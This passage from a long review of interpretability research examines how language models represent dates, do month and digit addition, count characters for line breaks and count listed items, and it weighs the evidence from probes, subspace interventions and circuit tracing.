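because a month covers about 30 degrees of the circle. Gemma's score of 0.981 in layer 1 is barely higher. Scores near 1 also require the day of the month, but the numeral in the prompt supplies it. A high R² for dates that the prompt states outright is therefore weaker evidence than a high R² for a city's latitude, which the model has to recall.

### A subspace trained to do damage

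In DAS as Geiger and colleagues designed it, a swap has to produce a specific new answer. Replacing March 15th with April 14th in the opening question, for example, should change 99 to 69. The version in *When and How Long?* involves no swaps. It searches for four directions whose removal makes the correct answer as improbable as possible. (The paper describes the training as minimising the error, which would find harmless directions, but the reported values make sense only if the training maximised it.)

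Such a search can succeed by breaking something other than the calculation. After the removal, Gemma no longer began its answers with a whole number, whereas a model that had only lost the dates should still give numbers, even if they were wrong. The negative log-probability of the correct answer also rose by 69. If the model had spread its probability evenly over its vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, this measure would have been only ln 256,000, or about 12.5, so the removal did more than delete information.

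Removing the ten strongest attention heads raised the same measure by only about 0.5. The proposed circuit therefore explains very little of the damage.

Random directions are a weak comparison for directions that a search selected for the damage they do. Removing them also takes away much less of the activation. The DAS subspace contained 19% of the activation's length and the random subspaces about 4%, so the squared length removed differed by a factor of more than 20. The principal components, which were not selected for damage, show how much the amount removed can matter.

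Removing the DAS subspace evidently does not destroy Gemma's ability to produce numbers in general, which supports a more specific effect. Gemma still answered all 80 addition questions and all 80 counting questions correctly after the removal. On a third set, about what remains after some items are taken away, its accuracy fell from 37.5% to 27.5%.

Removing the subspace may still disrupt a particular form of question. In one run, it lowered accuracy from 36% to 0% on the original wording, but only from 17.5% to 8.5% on reworded questions. The layer 1 features most closely aligned with the subspace respond to forms of "to be", such as the "is" just before the answer. Fadnavis and colleagues regard these features as the grammatical frame of a calculation that the four directions carry jointly. It is equally plausible that the subspace helps the model recognise this form of question and indicates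 that a number should follow.

### What survives when the probe's directions are gone

The finding that the probe's directions can be removed without loss is also open to doubt, because removing them may not erase the date. The model might store the date twice, as in Jiang's example. Even a single copy can survive the removal, because the weights that best read a quantity need not point in the direction along which the quantity varies.

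Suppose an activation has two entries, (y + n, n), where y is the date with a variance of 1 and n is unrelated noise with a variance of 0.01. The best probe subtracts the second entry from the first to recover y exactly, so its weights point along (1, −1). Removing that direction leaves y/2 + n in both entries, and a new probe could still predict y with an R² of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.01), or 0.96. Gemma's probe may likewise use directions that can be removed while leaving the date readable, since they contained only 3% of the activation's length, slightly less than random directions did.

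LEACE is designed to avoid this problem. Removing the date with LEACE did no harm, which is the best evidence in the paper that Gemma does not need a linearly readable date in layer 1. But the researchers fitted both LEACE and the probe to prompts containing one date, whereas the duration questions contain two. It is also unclear from the paper whether they removed the date from every token. If they removed it only from the last token before the answer, later layers could still have taken the dates from their tokens in the question.

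Because 58% of the answers were already wrong, a removal could also change many of them to other wrong answers without affecting the score. Measuring how many days each answer moved would be more sensitive. A model that gets most questions wrong may also lack a single reliable procedure for researchers to find.

The untrained network and the LEACE result are good reasons not to assume that the model uses a date just because the date is readable. But the experiments do not rule out that the model uses the readable date in some layers, and they do not show that the four DAS directions carry out the calculation.

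### Circles of weekdays and months

Questions such as "What month is six months after August?" involve one date and one number, which makes swaps easier to design. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found circular features for weekdays and months and concluded that models use them to answer such questions.

They were looking for features that need more than one dimension. By their definition, a two-dimensional feature is reducible if its axes can be rotated and shifted so that the two coordinates are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or so that the feature splits into separate features that are never active together, such as one for each breed of dog. Points around a circle meet neither condition, because one coordinate always limits the other to at most two values, and no straight line contains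 a large share of the points.

To find such features, they used sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They grouped similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and measured how close each result was to being reducible. The weekdays and the months each formed a circle in order in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, as did the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. Karkada and colleagues' theory of co-occurrence would predict such circles.

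Engels and colleagues then intervened on the circles for the day or month in the question, using Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They concluded that the circles are the fundamental unit of computation for sums in which the count restarts after 7 days or 12 months. A model could naturally do such sums by rotation. If each month takes up 30 degrees, August is at 240 degrees. Adding six months, or 180 degrees, gives 420 degrees, which is the same position as 60 degrees, or February.

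### Adding 6 and 8 to get February

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B uses a different procedure. It adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

They used DAS with swaps at the last token of the question. For example, they took the part of the activation that should carry the starting month from "six months after October" and put it into "two months after April". If that part carries only the starting month, the answer should become December. Just before layer 18's neurons act, swapping the starting point or the number to add gave the predicted answer 93 to 99% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. Just after they act, swapping the starting month worked far less often, while a new subspace carried the result. Layer 18 therefore seems to combine the two inputs.

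The most informative swaps were between month questions and plain addition. When the researchers moved the result from "6 + 8 =" into a month question, Llama tended to answer "February". These swaps worked about as often as Llama normally answers month questions correctly. When they moved the result from "six months after August" into an addition question, Llama answered 14. More than 60% of the swaps into addition questions gave the predicted sum, counting answers that were 100 too high, such as 114.

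These swaps distinguish addition from rotation. Sums of 9 and 21 both give September, so they share a position on a circle of 12 months. If Llama had rotated around that circle, swapping either result into an addition question should have had the same effect. Instead, Llama answered 9 in one case and 21 in the other. When Llama had given the wrong month, as it did for "twenty months after October", the swap still produced the correct sum 63% of the time, so many of its errors arise when it converts a correct sum into a month.

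The model's ordinary accuracy points the same way. With rotation, passing December should be no harder than passing April, but it is:

| Question | Sum within one cycle | Sum beyond the end of the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 55% |
| Weekdays | 95% | 65% |
| Hours | 100% | 61% |

To find out how Llama represents the sum, Feucht and colleagues used plain addition questions to fit probes for sine and cosine waves. The probes worked for periods that suit base 10, such as 2, 5 and 10. The same waves appeared in questions about months, weekdays and hours, and changing them changed the answers. For example, "four months after March" has a sum of 7, and setting the waves to 6 should change the answer from July to June. This worked well on average, but the researchers had to make the waves ten times their normal size, and the change had little effect on some questions, so the model must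 also use other information.

In layer 18, 28 neurons (0.2% of the layer) write most of the sum. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, and on months from 81% to 37% when the number to add was at most 12. Setting all the other neurons in the layer to zero instead left accuracy at 86% and 78%. Each of the 28 neurons has a response that repeats with a particular period as the sum increases. For instance, one of the two neurons with period 2 responds when the sum is odd.

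The weekday swaps are weaker evidence of exact sums, because weekdays, unlike months, have no obvious numbering, and Feucht and colleagues chose each numbering to fit the results. The swaps worked best with Monday counted as 5, but the changes to the waves worked best with Saturday counted as 0, which would make Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues say they do not understand how the model numbers weekdays. Zeroing the 28 neurons did also lower accuracy on weekdays, from 92% to 41%.

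### Whether both accounts can hold

Both accounts can be right about different steps. Feucht and colleagues found the circle at the token naming the day or month throughout the model's layers. At the last token, a circle for the answer appeared reliably only in layers 22 to 25, after layer 18 had combined the inputs. So Llama could represent August on a circle, pass on the number 8, add 6, and represent the answer on a circle again.

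Changing August to September on the first circle would then change the answer by one month, whether the model rotates or adds. The interventions by Engels and colleagues support the claim that the circle carries the month's identity, but they do not show that the model rotates. For Llama 3.1 8B, the distinct results for 9 and 21 strongly favour addition. Feucht and colleagues studied only that model, so Mistral 7B might work differently. They also did not examine how Llama converts 14 to February.

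The swaps are strong evidence for the value account. The model can use the result of "six months after August" in place of the result of "6 + 8", although the two questions share little wording. The model presumably learned that August is month 8 from text in which the two occur together, but the sum depends on the numbers, not on which months and numerals usually appear near each other. The model adds months, hours and plain numerals in the same way, which comes close to calculation as defined at the start, even though it often fails to convert the result back to a month.

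These results are also evidence against a general rule that probes find different directions from the ones the model calculates with. In layer 18 of Llama, the addition probes overlap substantially with the subspaces that DAS found through swaps. Fadnavis and colleagues found almost no overlap for addition in Gemma, but they tested layer 2, probably before the model had computed a sum, and trained their subspace to damage the model's performance. A probe can find directions that the model uses if it is trained on the right quantity in the layer where the model computes that quantity.

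Feucht and colleagues did not test questions about the interval between two dates. Their addition mechanism does not explain how a model calculates the 99 days between March 15th and June 22nd, which would require subtraction and the lengths of the months.

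## Addition: memorised statistics, heuristics or an algorithm

Llama answers "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8, but that doesn't show how it adds. When a model writes no intermediate steps and the answer is a single token, its layers have to produce the sum in one forward pass. The model could recall the sum from its training text, combine heuristics that each narrow down the answer, or carry out a general algorithm.

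### Common numbers and rare ones

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) looked for signs of recall in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Its training text is public, so they could count how often each number appears there. They gave the model addition and multiplication problems in which the first number was below 100 and the second was from 1 to 50. They then compared its accuracy on problems whose first number was among the most frequent tenth with its accuracy on problems whose first number was among the least frequent tenth.

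With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 36% of the multiplications right, and its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher for frequent numbers than for rare ones. It did over 20 points better with 24 than with 23. For addition it got 88% right, with a gap of 17 points. Ranking questions instead by how often the first number and the correct answer occur near each other widened the gaps to 90 points for multiplication and 22 for addition. A 90-point gap means the model got at least 90% of the most frequent group right and at most 10% of the least frequent.

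Razeghi and colleagues argue that a model that had learned to multiply should do about equally well with 23 and 24. But they make no causal claim, and frequency correlates with other things that affect accuracy. Common numbers tend to be small or round, and 20 × 7 is easier than 83 × 7 by most methods. A model that calculates could also do worse with rare numbers because it has learned less precise vectors for them. The results are good evidence against a procedure that works equally well for all numbers, but weak evidence that the model looks up stored answers.

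GPT-J showed no gap between rare and common numbers on one task, converting decades to years, which it did perfectly once it had 16 examples. The conversion only requires putting a zero on the end of the number, so the model may have learned that rule. Razeghi and colleagues also say they may have counted the wrong words for this task.

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, give a reason to expect that frequency affects how a model represents things as well as what it can recall. They studied facts such as which instrument Miles Davis played, not numbers. For each kind of fact, they tested whether one linear formula could replace the model's layers between the activation s for the musician and the activation o for the instrument:

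o ≈ Ws + b

If the formula is right, it can be used to edit the activation for Miles Davis so that the model answers "guitar" instead of "trumpet". The success rate of such edits correlated at 0.82 with the logarithm of how often the two names occur together. For the two models with 6 to 7 billion parameters, it exceeded 90% once pairs occurred together about 1,000 to 2,000 times on average. For a model with 1 billion parameters, this took about 4,400 times. These thresholds held at every stage of training tested.

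A model can also answer correctly without this linear form. Stars and their constellations occurred together only about 21 times on average, and the edits worked in 44% of cases, yet the model named the right constellation 84% of the time. If numbers behave like names, a rare number might have a less usable representation, and the model would calculate with it less accurately. This would produce the gaps in GPT-J even if the model stored no sums, but neither study tests this link.

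### Approximate size and last digit

Researchers have to look inside a model to see how it adds. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer model, on sums of two numbers up to 260. It then got 99.7% of new sums right, which it could not have done by memorising the sums in this training.

They translated each layer's contribution into a score for every possible answer from 0 to 520. For 15 + 93, some layers raised the scores of all numbers near 108, while the neurons in layer 33 gave even numbers higher scores. They then split these scores into waves with periods of 520/k, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Long waves give higher scores to numbers of about the right size. Short waves, which they defined as those with k of at least 50 (a period of at most 10.4), give higher scores to numbers with the right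 last digit or the right remainder when divided by 2 or 5.

To test whether the model needs both, they removed the long or the short waves from the output of its attention, of its neurons, or of both. The table gives the accuracy that remained:

| Waves removed | From attention | From neurons | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long (approximate size) | 99% | 36% | 6% |
| Short (remainders) | 78% | 98% | 27% |

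The model's errors also fit this division. Removing the neurons' long waves made its answers wrong by 10, 50 or 100 but left the last digit right. Removing the short waves from attention made its answers wrong by less than 6. This is strong evidence that the model combines an approximate size with exact remainders.

The model was trained specifically on addition, so other models might work differently. Zhou and colleagues found the same waves in GPT-J and Phi-2, which had no such training, but did not try removing them. Of GPT-J's errors, 93% were multiples of 10, as we would expect if it usually gets the last digit right but sometimes gets the size of the answer wrong.

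Training on ordinary text supplies part of what the model needs for this method. GPT-2-XL trained on addition alone, from random weights, developed no short waves. It reached 94% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. A smaller version of GPT-2 reached only 54% from random weights, but 100% when it started with the number vectors from a model trained on text. These vectors come from the statistics of text, but training can use them to build a procedure that works for new sums.

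### Adding angles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose a specific procedure that models without special training use to add. They studied GPT-J (81% correct), Pythia-6.9B (77%) and Llama 3.1 8B (98%) on all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They describe the activation at a number *a* as a weighted combination of nine functions: *a* itself, and a sine and a cosine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this a generalised helix because a line combined with a circle makes a helix.

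To check that GPT-J uses the helix, they gave the model a sum with a different first number and replaced the activation at that number with the fitted helix for a. This raised the score of the answer a + b by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the real activation for a, 6.1 for the nine main directions of variation, and 3.1 for a polynomial with nine terms. The helix's circles alone, without its straight line, raised the score by 6.8. The helix therefore preserves most of what GPT-J uses for addition. It did less well on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so it is not a complete account of how the model represents numbers.

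On a circle, adding two numbers means adding their angles. For 36 + 59, the angles are:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Total | What the total indicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95, or 95 plus a multiple of 100 |

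Neighbouring numbers on the circle with period 100 are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error in reading it gives 94 or 96 instead of 95. The circles with shorter periods correct such errors, and would be unnecessary if the model could read the first one perfectly. The straight part of the helix separates 95 from 195, which share a point on the circle with period 100.

Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, a name from earlier work on small networks. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two helices to the last token. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 then produce the helix for the sum, and later neurons convert it into scores for the possible answers.

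The middle step is the least certain. A network that stores only sines and cosines cannot add angles directly. It would have to use an identity such as

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

and Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find this computation in the model. Their main evidence for the step is that the activation at the last token fits a helix for the sum. But any method that arrives at 95 has to represent 95 somehow, and these models represent numbers as helices anyway. The result shows the form of the answer but not that rotation produced it.

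When the researchers left only 1% of GPT-J's neurons unchanged and fixed the others at their average values, the model still completed 80% of the sums. The inputs to these neurons rise and fall with a, b and a + b, mostly with the periods of the helix. Replacing the inputs with waves fitted to them preserved about three quarters of the performance.

### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two sizes of Llama 3, and reached an apparently opposite conclusion. They say the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers.

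In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last token, and neurons in the second half of the layers produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, are enough. Many of them respond to a simple pattern. One neuron active for 226 − 68 responds whenever the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when a number is even or has a particular last digit, or when both numbers are the same. Each neuron raises the scores of many answers, and the correct one, 158, ends up with the highest score because more of the neurons raise it.

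The researchers matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to a pattern of this sort. That figure is not very informative, because they tried many ranges and remainders for each neuron and accepted an overlap of 60%. Their experiments with silenced neurons are better evidence. Silencing all neurons of one type lowered accuracy, which started at about 95%, by an average of 29 points on questions that fit the pattern and by less on other questions. Silencing the neurons that should matter for a particular question lowered accuracy much more than silencing the same number of neurons with unrelated patterns. In Pythia-6.9B, silencing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, even early in training.

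The heuristics conflict less with the helix than the two papers' titles suggest. A neuron that responds to every sum ending in 8 follows a wave with period 10, and a neuron that responds to a range of results could be using a wave with a longer period. Both papers may partly describe the same neurons in different terms.

They do differ on whether the model forms the sum before it produces an answer. In the Clock algorithm, some layers construct the sum and later ones use it. If the neurons only made particular answers more likely, the model would not need to represent the sum separately. Feucht and colleagues' swaps between month questions and plain addition favour an intermediate sum, at least in Llama 3.1 8B. After a swap, the model answered 14 to an addition question, which it could not have done if the neurons had only made the word "February" more likely.

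### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, also combines approximate size with an exact last digit. Researchers at Anthropic used the method described in *Circuit Tracing* to trace how the model answers 36 + 59. The method replaces the model's neurons with a component that imitates them but is easier to interpret, then follows which features contribute to which others.

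The sum takes two parallel paths:

1. Some features respond to the approximate size of each number, and others to its last digit.
2. On one path, the approximate sizes combine into an estimate of about 92.
3. On the other path, a feature responds to the combination of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. It activates features for answers that end in 5.
4. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

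The tens digits of 36 and 59 add up to only 8, and the extra ten in the answer comes from the estimate. No step carries a one, unlike in the method children learn at school. This works for any sum if the last digit is right and the estimate is off by less than 5, because only one number fits both.

The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that does not look like arithmetic, such as a citation of volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960, where the model has to predict the year of publication. The year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998.

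This is strong evidence against recall of the string "36 + 59 = 95", since nothing like that string appears in the citation. It also favours the value account, because the feature has the same effect among very different words. The intervention is stronger evidence than the diagram of the two paths, because the diagram describes the imitation, which can differ from the real model.

### Where heuristics end and an algorithm begins

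Heuristics and algorithms can both use memorised parts, so the presence of such parts does not distinguish the two. The school method of addition is an algorithm, and it needs a memorised table of the 100 sums of two single digits.

A better test is whether the answer would always be right if every part worked perfectly. Comparing lengths only by which numeral and which unit is larger fails this test, as the comparisons of 110 cm and 130 cm with 1.2 m showed. Combining an exact last digit with an estimate within 5 of the sum passes it.

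Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 questions that Llama 3 8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong ones had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. The model's errors therefore seem to come from patterns that work imprecisely rather than from missing patterns. This is only modest evidence, because the sample is small and the difference in support is slight.

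Adding longer numbers is a stricter test. The school method handles numbers of any length with the same table and carrying rule. A neuron for results between 150 and 180 does not help with a result of 4,000, so covering larger results this way takes more neurons. For a limited range of numbers, enough patterns can produce every correct answer, so accuracy alone cannot distinguish them from a general rule.

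Whether this mechanism is an algorithm depends on how general an algorithm has to be. It works for combinations of numbers not seen in training, at least within a range, so it counts as calculation in the sense used here. But these experiments don't show that it extends to longer numbers, where a model has to write its answer over several tokens, so it does not count as an algorithm for addition in general.

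### An answer written one digit at a time

This problem already arises in some models with two-digit answers. Google's Gemma4-12B-it, for example, writes 52 as "5" and then "2". In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) investigated whether the model has the whole answer before it writes the "5".

They used DAS to find 22 directions in layer 43 of 48, at the last token before the answer. Swapping in the values along these directions from another question made the model give that question's answer 69 to 86% of the time. They then separated the nine directions most closely tied to the vectors that the model uses to score the ten digits for the next token from the other 13, which have no direct effect on those scores.

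Replacing the nine directions gave the new answer's first digit a probability of 95%, compared with 14% for replacing the other 13. But the 13 directions affect the second digit. When the researchers took the nine directions from a question with the answer 52 and the 13 from one with the answer 57, the model usually wrote 57. Across all pairs of questions whose answers shared a first digit, the model wrote the full answer to the question that supplied the 13 directions in 69% of cases, compared with 9% when the 13 came from an unrelated number. In a separate test that supplied the shared first digit, the model gave the highest probability to that answer's second digit in 77.6% of cases.

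The model therefore has information about the second digit before it writes the first. Juan and colleagues conclude that the 13 directions hold the complete number for later use. A narrower reading is that they mainly pass on the next digit. For example, when the nine directions came from 52 and the 13 from 67, the most likely outcome was 57, which has the tens digit of 52 and the last digit of 67. Still, the 13 directions carry more than the last digit. By comparing them between different kinds of questions, the researchers could pick the right number out of 20 candidates 76% of the time. With the last digit alone, they would be right a little under half the time.

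The results also support the value account. The model can get 52 from 17 + 35 or 91 − 39, whether the calculation is given as text or as an image. Directions found with text had about half their usual effect on images, but 91% of it after a rotation and a change of scale. The model therefore arranges the numbers in much the same way for text and images, even though the images contain no word tokens for the calculation.

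The directions in layer 43 hold the result, but we can't tell from them how the model calculated it. The layer is near the end of the network, and the same arrangement appeared when the model only had to repeat a number. The directions also fit the helix poorly. The 11 that most resembled waves had only 23% of the full effect in Gemma, compared with 84% in Llama 3.1 8B, so an account of addition in one model may not apply to another.

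### Misaligned digits and missed carries

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested leading models from 2024 and 2025 on longer numbers. They asked each model for 10,000 sums of two numbers with 1 to 100 digits and told it to write only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers grew longer, and most models already made some errors at 20 digits.

Two kinds of error accounted for 92% of the mistakes by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 88% of those by Claude Opus 4.1 and 63% of those by GPT-5. In a misalignment error, the model shifts one number by a few places, for example by treating 555,555 + 123,456 as 5,555,550 + 123,456. In a close carry error, it carries a one when the digits in a column add to 9, or fails to carry when they add to 10. Gemini and GPT-5 mostly misaligned numbers, while Claude mostly made close carry errors.

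The misalignments are partly due to how models split text into tokens. GPT-5 receives a long number in groups of three digits, counted from the left, so the last group is shorter unless the number's length is a multiple of three. It was noticeably more accurate when the length was a multiple of three. An addition algorithm that worked on individual digits would not depend on how they were grouped.

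Errors on close carries seem to occur independently of one another. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability p, it should then get a sum with n of them right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. About a fifth of columns involve a close carry, so a sum of 50-digit numbers has about ten. If p is 2%, the model would get 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, of such sums right. Bie and colleagues found that this formula often came close to the real pattern of errors.

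These errors suggest that the models follow something like the school method but carry out some steps unreliably. If a model used a rough estimate of a column's total to decide whether to carry, we would expect most errors at totals of 9 and 10, on either side of the boundary. Such estimates would resemble those in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but Bie and colleagues studied only the models' answers, not their internal computation. Some of the models can also reason before they respond, so their errors do not necessarily show what they can do in one pass.

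The mechanisms found in small open models do not limit what 2026 systems can do in mathematics. The experiments are designed to stop those models from writing out intermediate steps, while a current system can write out steps, check them and run programs. Gemini 2.5 Pro was far more accurate on long sums when it could run code, and its remaining errors came from not using the code or from miscopying the result. Bie and colleagues point out that AI systems were already winning medals in international mathematics competitions and helping mathematicians solve open problems while they still made mistakes in long addition.

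## Counts and doses that the wording does not give away

A model can learn about numerals, months and cities from the words that appear near their names. But no word in the text names the number of characters since the last line break. The same word can appear 5 or 95 characters into a line, and two lines of equal length may have no words in common. If a feature tracks this count, word associations are a poor explanation for it.

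### Knowing when to break a line

Source code, old emails and court rulings often have lines of limited width. To predict where such a line ends, a model has to determine how long the line is so far, how wide lines can be in this document, and whether the next word will fit. Its input consists of tokens rather than characters, so it doesn't contain these lengths directly.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. In their main example, the line is 42 characters long and the limit is 50. The next word, "aluminum", takes ten characters with its space and full stop, which is too long to fit, so the model predicts a line break.

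The wider analysis used ordinary prose, stripped of its original line breaks and rewrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. Rewrapping moves a word to a new position in its line without changing the sentence around it, and each position occurs with many different words.

After layer 1, a linear probe predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985. But the average activations for the counts from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve rather than a straight line, with 95% of the curve's variance in six directions. The curve is one-dimensional because a single number, the count, determines where on it an activation lies. Individual features cover stretches of the curve, such as 35 to 55 characters or 45 to 65, and the stretches get longer as the count rises.

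Karkada and colleagues derived similar curves for months and years from how often the names occur together. Co-occurrence cannot explain the curve for character counts, since nobody writes "42" at the 42nd character of a line. Gurnee and colleagues explain it as a compromise. Placing 150 counts along a straight line would crowd them together or make the line extremely long, while giving each count its own direction would use up too much of the activation. A wavy curve is therefore not in itself a sign that a feature came from word co-occurrence.

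### Comparing the count with the width

The curve also lets the model compare two lengths. Before taking the dot product that gives an attention score, certain heads rotate the curve for the current count relative to the curve for the line width. In a simplified version with both lengths on a circle, at θ degrees per character, the score for count i and width k after a rotation of εθ degrees is

cos(θ(i + ε − k))

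The dot product is largest when k − i = ε, where i is the current character count and k is the line length, so that ε characters remain. A head with ε = 8 would respond most strongly to a count of 42 in a line of 50, and equally strongly to 92 in a line of 100. If counts and lengths were encoded as positions along one straight axis, the dot product would be proportional to i × k, which does not peak at any particular number of remaining characters.

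The first of three such heads that the researchers examined gave similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the three together distinguished the two counts. Near the end of the model, the representations of the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit on the line from those that do not.

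The interventions are the best evidence that the model uses the count. Removing its subspace from an early layer greatly worsened predictions only where the next token was a line break. Gurnee and colleagues then changed the count in the "aluminum" example by subtracting the average activation for 42 characters and adding the average for another count c:

a′ = a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

Doing this in only six directions changed whether the model broke the line. Each average is taken over all the tokens at a given count, so it contains little information about particular words. This strongly favours the view that features encode quantities.

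The count is still an estimate, and the researchers' probes are typically off by about five characters. Attention heads in the first layer in effect multiply the number of tokens since the last line break by the average token length, about four characters, and then adjust for longer or shorter tokens.

Word associations can also disrupt the model's counting. In records of changes to source code, the string "@@" can mark a point from which to start counting. Inserting it into the "aluminum" example without changing the line's length disrupted the model's prediction of a line break, and some of the counting heads attended to "@@" as well as to the last line break. Of the 180 two-character strings the researchers tried, most had a moderate effect, and those with a large effect were mostly code symbols such as ">>" and "||". "@@" also affected the model's answers about which of two lines was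 shorter. The contexts in which "@@" usually appears evidently influence where the model starts counting, which can make the count wrong, but the model still produces a count.

### The same curve in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for this structure in publicly downloadable models, using 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. For each model, the table gives the share of line breaks it predicted, the R² of a linear probe at its best layer, and the share of variance in its average activations that lies along their three main directions.

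| Model | Line breaks predicted | Probe's R² | Variance in three directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 0.87 | 94% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 0.85 | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | – | 0.79 | 97% |
| Pythia-160M | 36% | 0.74 | 95% |
| Pythia-410M | 64% | 0.72 | 97% |
| GPT-2 (all sizes for line breaks) | 12–20% | 0.36 | 79% |

The curve was clear in Llama, Qwen and Gemma 2 but much less orderly in GPT-2. Size does not explain the difference, because even the largest GPT-2 predicted far fewer line breaks than Pythia-410M, which has about a quarter as many parameters. T-Tech suggests that the training text matters more than size.

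A probe reads the count slightly better from the smaller Pythia model, but the larger one predicts nearly twice as many line breaks, so a count that a probe can read is not necessarily useful to the model. T-Tech made no interventions, so its results do not show which models use the curve. It also used only one line width. In a line of 150 characters, a count of 100 always means about 50 remain, so the probes could have been reading either the characters used or the characters left.

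In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), removing the helix-shaped part of the count at layer 5 had little effect on line breaking within the usual range of widths, but errors grew as the lines became wider. The model may have a second way to handle common widths, or the removal may have left enough of the count to handle them.

Not all ordered quantities produce such curves. Bassi and Tomar examined bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and numeric magnitude in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B. They found clean curves when the token alone determined the quantity. When a model had to combine information from several positions, the representation had more dimensions or no coherent shape. Claude's character count is an exception, because it forms a curve even though it depends on every token since the last line break.

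### A counter for listed items

A list that repeats one word, such as "apple, apple, apple, apple", controls for word associations more completely, because the average of the items' static vectors is the same for three apples as for nine.

Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, studied lists of up to nine items, mainly with Qwen2.5 7B. To read the count at an item, they copied the item's activation into a short prompt asking how many items there were, and recorded the model's answer. When the question came before the list, the first "apple" gave 1, the second gave 2, and so on. The probability of the right number was 100% for the first five items and 84% for the ninth.

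They next tested whether the model counts step by step. Take a list of five apples and a list of four, and replace the activations of the first two items in the shorter list with those of the last two in the longer one. If the model keeps a running count, the third item should now count as the sixth and the fourth as the seventh, so the answer should be 7. In general it should be

N(source) + N(target) − k

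where k is the number of items replaced. With two items replaced, Qwen2.5 gave the predicted answer a probability of 82%. The next item evidently continues from the latest count without going through the earlier items again.

The result depended on whether the question came before or after the list. When it came after, the probability fell to 10%, although the model's ordinary accuracy was 92% in both cases. The model must have another way of counting when the list comes first.

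A token's position in the prompt also rises with each item, so the supposed counter might track only position. Mixed lists provide evidence against this. In a list of two apples, three oranges and four peaches, the counts at the ends of the groups were 2, 3 and 4, so the count restarted with each new fruit. Restarting can also cause errors. In a list of two apples, three oranges and four more apples, the count at the last apple is 4, although the list contains six apples.

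The count also carried over to other words. Hasani and colleagues subtracted the average activation at one list position from the average at another. Adding the difference between the sixth and third positions, for example, to an item in the third position made the model count it roughly as the sixth. In *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, differences taken from lists of fruit gave the intended number in lists of animals 68% of the time on average. A feature that encoded only which words occur with fruit names would not be expected to do this.

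### Counting commas instead of items

The commas carried the count more clearly than the items did. In lists of nine different fruits, the seventh fruit gave 7 with a probability of 7%, while the comma before it gave 7 with a probability of 94%. When the researchers replaced every comma's activation with the first comma's, accuracy dropped by 75 percentage points for lists that repeated one fruit and by 97 for mixed lists.

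Changing the commas in the text itself had a similar effect. These are the accuracies for lists of one repeated fruit, with the question at the end:

| Separators | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal commas | 92% | 94% |
| Other symbols for some commas | 8% | 17% |
| Some commas missing | 56% | 8% |
| Some commas repeated | 8% | 56% |
| No separators | 97% | 19% |

All these scores are multiples of 1/36, so there may have been as few as 36 lists, but most of the differences are too large to be due to chance. Qwen2.5 counts the items just as well without separators, but when commas are present, it relies on them even if they are misleading.

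The model keeps a running count, but it partly counts commas instead of items. This is a heuristic rather than a word association, since the number of commas usually indicates the number of items but doesn't have to. Because several counts can rise together, holding the words constant is not enough to establish which one a feature follows.

### Raising the dose

Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to emotion features in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They changed one number in a prompt, such as the dose of a painkiller, kept the wording almost constant, and measured how strongly the features responded.

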